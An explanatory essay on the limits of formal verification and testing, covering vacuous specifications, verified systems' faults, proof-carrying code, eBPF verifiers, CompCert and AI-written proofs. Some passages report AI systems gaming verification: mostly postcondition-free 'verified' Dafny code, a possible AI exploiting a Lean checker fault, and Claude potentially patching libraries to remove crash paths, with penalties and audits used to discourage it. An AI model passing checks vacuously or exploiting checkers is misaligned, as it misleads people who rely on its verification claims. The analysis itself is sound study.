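Some checks can never fail. In one example program for Chapar, a user who sees a post announcing a new photo should then be able to see the photo. The program should have checked for the photo, but it checked for the post again, inside a branch that runs only when the post is there.

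If no input can satisfy a specification's precondition, every program meets that specification, because there is no permitted input on which it could be wrong. AI tools that turn ordinary mathematics into formal statements sometimes create such preconditions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a test in which a tool translated the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The tool declared $x$ to be a whole number, and no whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the false claim became provable.

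A specification can also be precise but describe the wrong behaviour, as the requirements for the A340's fuel computers did. Formal verification would have shown that the software met those requirements.

### A model that differs from the machine

A *binary search* finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that can't contain the value. The variables `low` and `high` mark the ends of the part still to search, and the program computes the middle as `(low + high) / 2`. Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls* and also tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a fault. The version Bloch had written for Java's standard library had the same fault, which went unnoticed for about nine years.

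The proof treats `low` and `high` as ideal whole numbers, whose average always lies between them. But a signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 1.2 billion and `high` is 1.5 billion, their sum wraps around to about −1.6 billion, and the computed middle is about −0.8 billion. A Java program then stops with an error because list positions can't be negative, while a C program behaves unpredictably. The fault appears only in lists of about a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

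Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the overflow because no step produces a number larger than `high`. A proof about 32-bit arithmetic would have exposed the fault, since it has to show that every result fits. The proof of `largest` can meet this extra requirement because the only addition there, `i + 1`, never exceeds $n$.

Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that people must test it too. The case also shows the limits of testing, because two decades of tests and use had missed the fault. Even Bloch's first fix for C was unsafe, as a reader pointed out in 2008. It still added two numbers whose sum could overflow, and the C standard doesn't define the result.

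Verdi had a fault of this kind in code generated from a verified function, and the proof didn't cover memory use. The function called itself once for each log entry that a lagging server had missed, and each call used some memory. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the memory for these calls ran out and the server trying to bring it up to date crashed.

### Unverified code around the verified part

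Verified code usually reaches the network and the disk through a layer of ordinary code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the *shim layer*. They assigned 11 of the 16 defects to this layer, including Verdi's memory fault. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang.

Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data to disk so that a server could recover after a crash. The unverified code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between these steps lost data. Also, if a recovering server couldn't open the snapshot, it assumed that none existed. A temporary problem, such as too many open files, could therefore make it answer as if the saved operations had never happened.

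The proof of Chapar's protocol is correct for a reliable network, but Chapar's shim layer sent data over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A single lost packet could permanently hide an update from some clients, and a duplicate could overwrite new data with old.

The researchers found no shim-layer defects in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. This is consistent with verification removing faults from the parts it covers, though a comparison of three systems is weak evidence.

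### A fault in the checker

All three tool defects were in IronFleet's verification setup. Two could make it accept incorrect programs, one when the machine had incompatible libraries and the other when the operating system sent a signal that interrupted the process. The third prevented verification altogether, so it could not make the setup accept an incorrect program.

These defects were in the scripts and supporting code around the verifier. Fonseca and colleagues didn't search the verifier, the operating system or the hardware, so their count doesn't show how reliable those components are.

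### When AI writes the specification

A proof checker still catches invalid proofs when a language model writes the program, the specification and the proof, but it doesn't check whether the specification is worth meeting. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten solutions to each of the 164 short problems in the HumanEval benchmark.

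The verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier checked only that the program would finish and avoid certain errors, not that it would return the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. The share was 2.7% and 2.3% on two other benchmarks. Although almost every HumanEval solution counted as verified, only 77.4% passed an extended set of tests.

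Some of the other 98.1% of specifications may still have been useful, because the researchers' check looks only for a reference to a named definition and so rejects a good postcondition written directly into the program. It also accepts a bad postcondition that refers to a named definition. In one of their examples, `MaxCorrect` allows any answer of zero or more, so a program can return 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7. The earlier method's example prompt also contained no postcondition, and the model copied its form. The result mainly shows that a verification rate means little unless someone also reports what the programs had to satisfy.

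Vempaty and colleagues then used their own system, which rejects any component without such a reference, to produce Rust programs. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely reason, but mistakes in the translation, the test setup or the tests themselves could also contribute.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied larger tasks, using AI agents and many automatic checks to write formal specifications for all 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Verifying whole repositories would have been impractical, so they modelled only the new or changed code and stated assumptions about the functions it calls. Each specification had to accept a formal version of the developers' fix and reject a formal version of the original faulty code.

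They then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 under different conditions. For conditions with a verifier, the figure is an average over three verifiers.

| What the AI agent had | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Only the problem report and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The locations that needed changing | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

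A correct specification helped the agent a great deal, and only about a third of the gain came from showing it where to make changes. Writing its own specification didn't help at all. In a separate experiment, the agent had to write a specification and a program that met it, without submitting a repair. Only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. The most common problem, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only some of the behaviour the repair required. Ma and colleagues conclude that writing specifications is now the main obstacle to verified code generation.

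Part of the benefit of a correct specification may come from flaws in the benchmark. The agents that built the specifications could see the hidden tests, and some of those tests check for things that are not in the problem report. A supplied specification might therefore have revealed requirements that nobody could have inferred from the report. The auditors were also language models, and Ma and colleagues describe the auditors' verdicts as evidence, not proof.

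In the experiment, AI auditors also looked for inputs on which a repair that passed the hidden tests behaved differently from the developers' own fix. They found such inputs for nearly a third of the repairs. The hidden tests had missed all of these differences, though some may not be errors.

AI-written models have similar problems. According to Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

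### Does a proof need readers?

Some critics object to program verification in principle. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that it was "bound to fail". Ten years earlier, in Rome, Perlis had defended well-chosen tests against Hoare.

Their argument begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Someone explains a proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Confidence grows through this social process, in which formal logic plays little part. Even published proofs can be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

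De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs are so long and tedious that nobody reads them, discusses them or builds on their ideas, so people can only accept them on faith or reject them. They added that real programs keep changing and often need very complicated specifications.

Proof checkers address much of this argument, because they find wrong steps in long proofs far more reliably than readers do. An undated teaching note from the University of Edinburgh suggests that full formal proof may always have been the ideal, and that mathematicians relied on a social process because they couldn't produce such proofs without computers. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) agree that proof is a social activity but argue that formal verification can make the collaboration easier. The Edinburgh note also credits the 1979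 paper with correctly predicting that proving complete industrial programs correct would not become routine.

The argument still applies to specifications, which people have to read, argue about and try on examples.

*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the 1979 paper because AI has revived interest in verification. AI agents write code that programmers don't fully understand, and they also make proofs easier to produce. According to Aktagon's summary of the post, which has the same title (2026), Gavran thinks the paper's strongest point is that reliability also depends on practices such as peer review, reuse of proven designs and layers of protection. Gavran also accepts that translating informal requirements into a formal specification is an unverified step that can lose information. But the paper's claim that automatic verification is out of reach,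 plausible then, has become much weaker now that language models can help write proofs.

Gavran rejects the paper's warning that a "VERIFIED" stamp would make programmers understand their programs less and neglect other defences. In *Verified but Vacuous*, most of the programs with such a stamp had no postcondition, which is a reason to take the warning more seriously. This doesn't show that anyone relied on the stamp, but a buyer who saw only the 99.1% figure could easily have relied on it.

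### Can a proof be about a physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm or an abstract machine, because people define how those behave. But a running program is a physical process, and in his view no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. Finding that out takes observation and experiment.

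The binary search fault only partly illustrates this, because a model with 32-bit integers instead of ideal ones would have exposed it. But no model of a chip can rule out a manufacturing defect or a random bit flip. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar argument about proofs that cover the world outside the computer, which would need accurate models of that world and accurate data about its starting conditions.

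Fetzer is right that a proof can't guarantee how hardware will behave, but a proof is still useful because it can rule out mistakes in the program's logic, which are the same in every copy. Tests can then check the chips. Engineers similarly use a model of steel to calculate how much load a bridge can carry, then test samples of the steel.

### Is a bug report easier to check?

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that a bug report is easier for an outsider to check than a claim of verification. When a tester reports a fault, another person can run the same input and see the failure. Someone who receives a claim of verification has to judge the definitions, the model and the prover, which are all hard to check, although they don't need to check the proof itself. The claim also covers every permitted input, so a mistake in any of these parts can undermine it.

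Keles notes that people trusted well-known verified systems such as seL4 because reviewers had examined them and other researchers had built on them. This is much the same social process that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible for program proofs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software about a thousandfold, far too much for that kind of scrutiny. When people discuss new proofs in the language Lean, they even consider the possibility that an AI system has exploited a fault in the checker.

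Keles is still optimistic about verification but wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties they proved, about which system, and what they had to trust.

Bug reports are easier to check partly because a report only has to show that one fault exists. But a tester who claims that a program rarely fails has to defend an operational profile and an oracle, which can be as hard for an outsider to check as a specification.

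### Testing and reviewing what a proof assumes

A proof can't show that its own specification and assumptions are correct, so developers have to review and test them. To check whether a specification is too weak, they can damage the program, for example by removing statements, and run the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what those statements did. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically. The technique is mutation testing with a verifier in place of the tests, and it can reveal omissions like IronFleet's.

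Developers can also prove properties of the specification itself. For `largest`, they could try to prove that the specification allows only one result for each list. The proof would fail for the weak version, because for readings of 3, 5 and 4 it allows 5, 6 and every larger integer. A reviewer who knows the plant still has to decide whether the largest reading is the right value to compute.

Tolmach and Klaus suggest checking a model by running it and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. Fonseca and colleagues tested the shim layer by duplicating and reordering packets, interrupting disk writes and returning false errors from the operating system. Together, their tools detected 13 of the 16 defects but missed Verdi's memory fault, the Chapar check that could never fail, and one of the two defects that let incorrect programs pass.

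These methods have the usual limits of testing, but they have to cover much less code than tests of a whole unverified system. The specifications, shim layers and supporting tools in the three systems typically came to only a few hundred lines.

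## What is proof-carrying code, and where is it used?

*Proof-carrying code* is a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or which tools they used. Without such a proof, the recipient usually has to trust the supplier's claim to have verified the program.

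Necula and Lee wanted to let ordinary programs add code to an operating system's kernel (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). Code can run faster there, but a faulty or malicious addition can overwrite anything in memory. The usual protection was to check each memory access while the code ran, which slowed it down.

### From the policy to the running program

The protocol has six steps. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) adds the treatment of loops.

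1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It covers the program's precondition, what each machine instruction may do, and which rules of logic a proof may use.
2. The supplier compiles the program to machine code and annotates every loop with an invariant.
3. The supplier computes a logical formula, the *verification condition*, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The supplier then finds a proof of it and attaches the proof to the code.
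4. The recipient computes the verification condition again, from the machine code that arrived.
5. The recipient's proof checker confirms that the attached proof proves this condition.
6. The program runs, as often as the recipient likes, without run-time safety checks.

Step 4 ensures that the proof is about the code the recipient received. If the recipient accepted the supplier's copy of the formula, the supplier could attach a valid proof about a different program.

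Necula and Lee's example, in simpler notation, is a kernel table in which each user has a tag at address $a$ and a data word at $a+8$. A user's code may read both, may change the data only if the tag is not zero, and may not touch anything else. This code adds 1 to the data when the tag allows it:

```
tag  = load(a)
data = load(a + 8)
if tag == 0: return
store(a + 8, data + 1)
return
```

The tool that computes the verification condition works backwards from the last line. Each load adds a requirement that the address is readable, each store adds a requirement that it is writable, and each branch makes the requirements after it conditional. For every address $a$ and memory $m$ that satisfy the precondition, the supplier has to prove

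$$\text{readable}(a) \wedge \text{readable}(a+8) \wedge \big(m[a] \neq 0 \Rightarrow \text{writable}(a+8)\big),$$

where $m[a]$ is the tag. The precondition guarantees all three parts, so the proof is short. Necula and Lee deliberately used a more awkward, hand-optimised version that found the tag by subtracting 8 from $a+8$. Its proof also had to show that $a+8-8=a$ in 64-bit arithmetic. Checking it took 1.4 milliseconds.

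### Tampering with the code or the proof

If an attacker deletes the line that tests the tag, the recipient computes a new condition that requires $a+8$ to be writable whatever the tag is. The precondition doesn't guarantee that, so the old proof fails and no valid proof can replace it. If the attacker edits the proof instead, the checker rejects it unless it is still a valid proof of the original condition.

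Some changes to the code still pass the check. Changing `data + 1` to `data + 2` does not change the condition to be proved, because the policy restricts where the program writes, not what it writes. The altered program is still safe under the policy, although it computes the wrong number. An attacker can also replace both the code and the proof, but the new pair passes only if the new code obeys the policy.

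### The packet-filter experiment

A *packet filter* selects which packets of data arriving from the network a particular application should receive. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha processor. Their policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, but write only to the scratch memory. It also allowed only forward jumps, which ensures that the filter finishes.

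| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| IP and address-lookup (ARP) packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |

They ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded on a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University, and compared them with three other ways of making filters safe:

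- The BSD Packet Filter, or BPF, interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it goes. It was about ten times slower.
- Modula-3 is a safe programming language whose compiler adds checks on memory accesses. Its filters took about twice as long.
- *Software fault isolation* inserts checks into the machine code itself. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster.

The last comparison best measures how much run time the proofs saved, because both versions used the same hand-written code and differed mainly in the inserted checks. The gap with BPF also includes the time spent interpreting a filter instead of running it directly, which a compiler could eliminate. The Modula-3 compiler could not use the fact that every packet is at least 64 bytes long, whereas the precondition supplied that fact for the proofs.

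Checking a proof delays the start, but only once. For the TCP filter, the time saved by running faster made up for this delay after 1,200 packets compared with BPF and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's average of 1,000 packets a second, that is about one second and half a minute, respectively.

### Why proofs are hard to find and cheap to check

Checking a proof is easy because its steps are already written out. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C. Finding a proof requires choosing the steps, and no general procedure can do this for every safe program. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times longer than checking. It sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a fact such as "a number greater than 0 is at least 0".

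Loops make a proof much harder to find because someone has to work out the loop invariants. Necula and Lee also proved the safety of a checksum routine for internet packets, and had to write its invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

The supplier produces the proof once, before delivery, and can use any method, including human help or analysis that takes a lot of computing time. A supplier who can't prove that a memory access is safe can add a run-time check before it, which makes the proof easier and the program a little slower. In principle, the size of a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the program, though this didn't happen in the 1996 examples.

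Necula doubted that proving finished machine code safe would scale to large programs, and preferred a *certifying compiler*. As it translates a program from a language whose rules already guarantee safety, such as Java, the compiler also produces a proof that the machine code is safe. Unlike CompCert, such a compiler doesn't have to be proved correct itself, because the recipient checks each of its outputs.

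### Foundational proof-carrying code

The recipient still has to trust the tool that computes the verification condition. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) points out that this tool had 23,000 lines of C in one commercial system, and a fault in it could make the recipient check a proof of the wrong formula. The rules of logic can also be wrong. Necula admitted to choosing the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose.

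Appel responded by removing the tool and most of the rules. The recipient defines, in a standard logic with a few axioms of arithmetic, what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. This definition gives no next state for an instruction that would break the policy, so a program is safe if it can never reach a state without a next one. The supplier must prove this about the program's machine code, along with any other rule the proof uses, such as one about data types.

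Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built a checker on this plan for the SPARC processor and counted the code that its user must trust:

| System | Lines to trust |
|---|---|
| Java virtual machines | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| SpecialJ, a conventional proof-carrying system for Java | 36,000 |
| Foundational proof-carrying code | under 2,700 |

The first web browsers that ran Java had about one security fault per 3,000 lines. At that rate, which is only a rough guide, SpecialJ would have about 12 such faults and the foundational system about one.

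The foundational system has 1,865 lines that define what "safe" means, and more than half of them describe SPARC instructions. A mistake in these lines would lead the checker to accept proofs of the wrong theorem. But omitting an instruction doesn't compromise safety, because the checker rejects any program that could execute it.

### Why so few programs carry proofs

Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a retrospective on Appel's project, reports that by 2005 the team had all the pieces of a working system. The system compiled Standard ML programs to SPARC machine code with a proof of memory safety. The project's lasting influence was on methods for proving properties of programs, which later tools such as Iris and VST use. Complete proof-carrying systems have mostly remained research prototypes.

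One obstacle to using proof-carrying code is the effort of producing proofs. Another is that suppliers and recipients have to agree on a policy and a logic, and Necula expected that choosing one for general use might be difficult. Easier protections also exist. Many suppliers sign their programs digitally, and Linux developers are extending this to kernel add-ons, as in KP Singh's *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* (2026). But a signature shows only where a program came from, not whether it is safe.

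*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former student of Necula's, gives the example of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. A new maintainer took it over and added a vulnerability that took effect only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. Checking the package's origin would have found nothing wrong. Requiring a proof would have stopped the new code only if the safety policy prohibited what it did, and a policy covering only memory safety might not have.

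### Java class files

Java uses a limited form of the idea on a very large scale. A compiler turns Java source code into *bytecode*, instructions for a virtual machine. Before running the bytecode, the virtual machine's *verifier* checks, for example, that the code never treats a number as the address of an object.

The Java bytecode verifier has to establish what type of value each variable holds at each point in the code. Branches that meet may have stored values of different types in the same variable, so early verifiers went over the code repeatedly until the inferred types stopped changing. Since Java 6, class files have included a table of the types at each point where branches meet, so the verifier needs only one pass to confirm that the table fits the code. If someone falsifies the table, either the check fails or the code is still correctly typed, as with a tampered proof.

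Necula's later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, treats Java verifiers as relatives of proof-carrying code. The table contains invariants, and the verifier supplies the rest of the argument. However, the policy is fixed and fairly weak. Java's types can't express that a position lies within a list, so the virtual machine checks this at run time. Users also have to trust the verifier and the compiler that turns bytecode into machine code.

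### eBPF, where the kernel does all the work

Linux does not require a proof for programs in eBPF, an extended version of the packet filter that Necula and Lee compared with theirs. Developers now use eBPF for security and performance monitoring as well as networking. The kernel takes a program in eBPF bytecode and analyses it from scratch. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) explains that the kernel's verifier follows the program's possible paths, records what values each register could hold, and skips paths that it has in effect already covered.

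The advantage is that the kernel doesn't depend on the compiler or any other outside tool. But the verifier has to find the whole argument for a program's safety within strict limits on time and memory, using approximations like the intervals described earlier. It therefore rejects some safe programs, and developers may have to rewrite them by trial and error.

The eBPF verifier has also become complicated enough to have many faults of its own. LWN, a Linux news site, reports a count of at least 73 bug fixes between kernel versions 6.3 and 6.13 among changes that touched only the verifier's main file. Not all of these affected safety, but a fault in the verifier can let a malicious program into the kernel, so most Linux distributions let only privileged users load eBPF programs. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that tries to prove that the verifier's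 tracking of values is sound. When a proof fails, Agni can produce a program that the verifier handles incorrectly. Its developers have run it on 16 kernel versions.

### Letting eBPF programs supply proofs

Sun (2025), in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, proposed combining the two approaches. The kernel's verifier works as before until it is about to reject a program. It then sends an automatic solver the fact it would need in order to continue. The solver runs in ordinary software outside the kernel and looks for a proof, and the kernel checks any proof it returns.

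In Sun's example, a program shifts a random 32-bit number so that only copies of its sign bit remain, which gives 0 or −1. It combines the result with −134, giving 0 or −134, and then discards 0. The next part runs only if the value is −136, which is impossible. The verifier's approximation allowed −136, so it analysed the unreachable code, found an error there and would have rejected the program. The solver proved that this code can't run, and the kernel checked the proof's 715 steps.

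Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000. In Sun's tests, the extended verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that the original verifier had rejected. Even the largest proofs, about 8 megabytes, took under three seconds to check.

Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, replied that Sun's collection contained about 1,500 program files and that many of their failures looked alike. Sun explained that many files came from the same source code compiled in different ways, and that the 512 were those for which the verifier had behaved differently. The 79% success rate may still depend heavily on a few common kinds of failure. The design also keeps the existing verifier, so the kernel accepts more safe programs but the verifier's faults remain.

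Fink and colleagues are trying something closer to the original idea. A tool outside the kernel finds all the invariants, for example that a pointer always stays before the end of a packet, and writes them into a certificate. A small checker in the kernel then confirms that the invariants are true and that they justify the memory accesses. *VEP* (2025) also puts only a small proof checker in the kernel, but relies on annotations that programmers add to their C code.

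Fink's prototype covers only part of eBPF, and the safety policy is one of the main open problems. Necula and Lee's filters could do little except read a packet, but an eBPF program can call many kernel functions, each with its own rules. The policy would have to change whenever those rules do.

### Proofs for AI-written code

Proof-carrying code was designed for suppliers whom the recipient has no reason to trust, so it suits code written by a language model. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) proposed *proof-carrying code completions* in *Vision Paper*. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains `..`". The system attaches matching preconditions to every function that could do damage, such as those that open or write files. The model must write code that provably meets these preconditions in Dafny, which has a built-in verifier. If verification fails, the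 model receives the errors and tries again.

The user therefore sets the requirement, and the model can't leave it out, as most of the postconditions were left out in *Verified but Vacuous*. The user also doesn't have to write any logic, although in the prototype the researchers translated the properties into preconditions by hand.

The researchers tried one task, adding a given file name to the path `/home/user/documents/`. OpenAI's GPT-4 first wrote a Python version that simply joined the two, so the name `../../etc/passwd` would produce a path outside the permitted folder. With the safety properties in place, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny version that passed the verifier on the first attempt, at a cost of about 11 cents. It did so partly by giving the function a precondition that bans such names, which leaves the caller to ensure that none are passed in. The researchers also checked that the precondition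 could be met.

One small task shows only that the method can work. Producing proofs for larger programs takes a lot of work, and researchers now use AI for that as well. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to automate it for systems software. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes work on Linux code written in the language Rust, in which AI systems look for proofs and the small core of the proof checker Lean checks every one. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes a hypothetical system in which AI agents trade new skills with agents they distrust and check a proof before installing each one.

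### How does this compare with a test report?

Suppose two suppliers each offer a packet filter for the same port. One sends a report that its filter handled 200,000 recorded packets correctly, and the other sends a proof that its filter complies with the kernel's policy.

The recipient of the report has to trust that the supplier ran those tests on this version of the filter, or rerun them. Even then, the filter might overwrite kernel memory whenever a packet contains one particular 64-bit number, which a malicious supplier would leave out of the tests. The proof rules this out for every packet, and the recipient can check the proof against the delivered machine code in about two milliseconds.

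The packet-filter policy places no condition on which packets the filter accepts. A filter that rejected every packet could therefore carry a valid proof, even though it would be useless and the first few tests would expose it. To get a proof that the filter's answers are correct, the recipient has to specify what a correct answer is, and the supplier then has much more to prove. Policies may also leave out *side channels*, such as a running time that depends on a secret.

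AI-written tests are especially weak evidence if the same model wrote the program. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gave three language models ten programming tasks with planted conflicts. In one, an online shop offered free delivery from $50 but also required that adding items never lower the total. A $49.99 order cost $54.98 with delivery, so adding a one-cent item would lower the total to $50.00. All three models noticed the conflict, resolved it differently, and wrote between 134 and 745 tests, which their programs all passed. Across the ten tasks, the programs violated the requests 33 times but passed all their own tests. Because the conflicts were planted, the study is a poor measure of how often AI-written code is wrong, but a customer who saw only the test results would not have learned that the shop's rules contradicted each other.

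Code can also have a valid proof and still not do what the customer wanted. Kamran and colleagues show an example in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed a function meant to fetch a user's public encryption key. The code read the private key instead. Its file path contains no `..`, so the code could have carried a valid proof that it obeyed the policy on file paths. A single test comparing the result with the user's public key would have caught the mistake.

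## How do tests and proofs compare in practice?

C compilers allow a fairly direct comparison of testing and proof. Researchers can give them all the same test programs, and one of the compilers has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

That compiler is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria wrote and verified in the proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq. Write $B(S)$ for the set of behaviours that a source program $S$ can show, and $T$ for the program that CompCert makes from it. If $S$ never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, the theorem guarantees that

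$$B(T) \subseteq B(S),$$

so the translation does only what the source allows. In 2011 the proof covered the optimisations and the generation of assembly code. It left out the front end, which reads the program text, and the separate tools that turn assembly code into an executable file.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random but legal C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, compared the checksums, and suspected any compiler that disagreed with the majority. This method would miss a mistake that most of the compilers shared. Knight and Leveson's results make that a reasonable worry, but the researchers never saw it happen.

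"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown faults found over three years of testing, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC faults the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also produced wrong code, but the faults were outside the part that the proof covered. Some were in the unverified front end. In two other cases, CompCert reserved memory with an instruction whose 16-bit field was too small for the amount, because the formal model of the processor didn't include that limit. The assembler rejected the result, so nobody would have run a wrong program. The researchers then spent about six CPU-years trying to make a newer version of CompCert produce wrong code, and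 failed. CompCert had none of the optimisation faults that they had found in all the other compilers.

Weak tests do not explain the clean result here, because the same random programs had exposed hundreds of faults in the other compilers. The comparison still slightly favours CompCert because it optimises less aggressively than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer places where faults can occur. Csmith also uses only part of the C language.

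### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied both methods to a much larger set of programs. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, had Anthropic's model Claude prove properties of 123 open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was already fuzzing.

A fuzzer can't use a library directly, so developers write a small program, called a *harness*, that passes the fuzzer's data to it. This one is for an imaginary library that reads data in pieces:

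```c
int fuzz_one(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint8_t out[64];
    stream *s = stream_open(data, size);
    if (s == NULL) return 0;
    stream_read(s, out, 64);      // copy up to 64 bytes into out
    stream_close(s);
    return 0;
}
```

The harness contains no expected results. Its oracle is whether the program crashes, and developers strengthen that oracle with *sanitizers*, extra checks that the compiler inserts so that an invalid memory access stops the program instead of quietly corrupting data. A fuzzer tries this on many values of `data`. The project's theorem covers all of them up to a limit:

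$$\forall d, e:\quad |d| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{run}(d, e)\ \text{ends normally}.$$

Here $d$ is the input and $e$ stands for everything the operating system might do in response to the program, including where it places the program's data in memory. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project produced these theorems. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Software then generates the theorem from that program and formal models of the processor and Linux, so nobody writes a specification by hand. Claude looks for a proof, and the core of Rocq checks it. If Claude finds a real fault, it patches the library, and the process repeats with a new theorem about the patched program.

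An AI system could cheat here by patching a library to remove anything that might crash. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs each patch affected, and logged every patch for audit.

Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the data, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original data. The blog kirancodes quotes a similar theorem about a version of the compression library zlib written in Lean, which holds for any data under a gigabyte. Another theorem is needed alongside it, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this one without compressing anything.

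### What the fuzzers had missed

The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of faults. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), these included logic errors as well as buffer overflows, one of them in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

Some of the faults occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because those run faster, so they would be unlikely to trigger such a fault even after years of fuzzing. A proof has to cover every permitted input, whatever its size.

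OSS-Fuzz had already removed the faults that fuzzing finds easily, so the hundreds of faults that proof found are in addition to those found by years of testing. They don't show that proof would have outperformed fuzzing if both had started from the same point. The count also doesn't show how many of these faults matter in practice.

### What the 239 theorems leave out

The theorems apply to programs that run in a single thread, have all their libraries built in, and use a fixed amount of memory on a modelled RISC-V processor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the theorems do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. Anthropic also released specifications that it could not prove for some targets. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem covers only the patched version.

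Most servers and personal computers don't use RISC-V. The same source code compiled for another processor is a different program and needs its own proof. Many of those machines use x86 processors, which have a much more complicated instruction set, but proofs about x86 programs have begun to appear. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program of this kind running as a Linux process.

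Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A theorem made from a test harness also misses these bugs unless the harness checks the program's answers.

Lim and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a theorem about a harness can be true even though the library has a bug. In their stream-reading example, the library should copy no more bytes than remain unread, but it mistakenly limits each request to the total length of the stream. The harness above reads only once, at the start of the stream, where the two limits are equal, so the theorem about it is true and Claude could prove it. But such a library is meant for reading a stream in pieces. If a client makes two reads of 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream, only 24 bytes remain for the second read, but the library still copies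 40, taking 16 of them from memory beyond the end of the stream.

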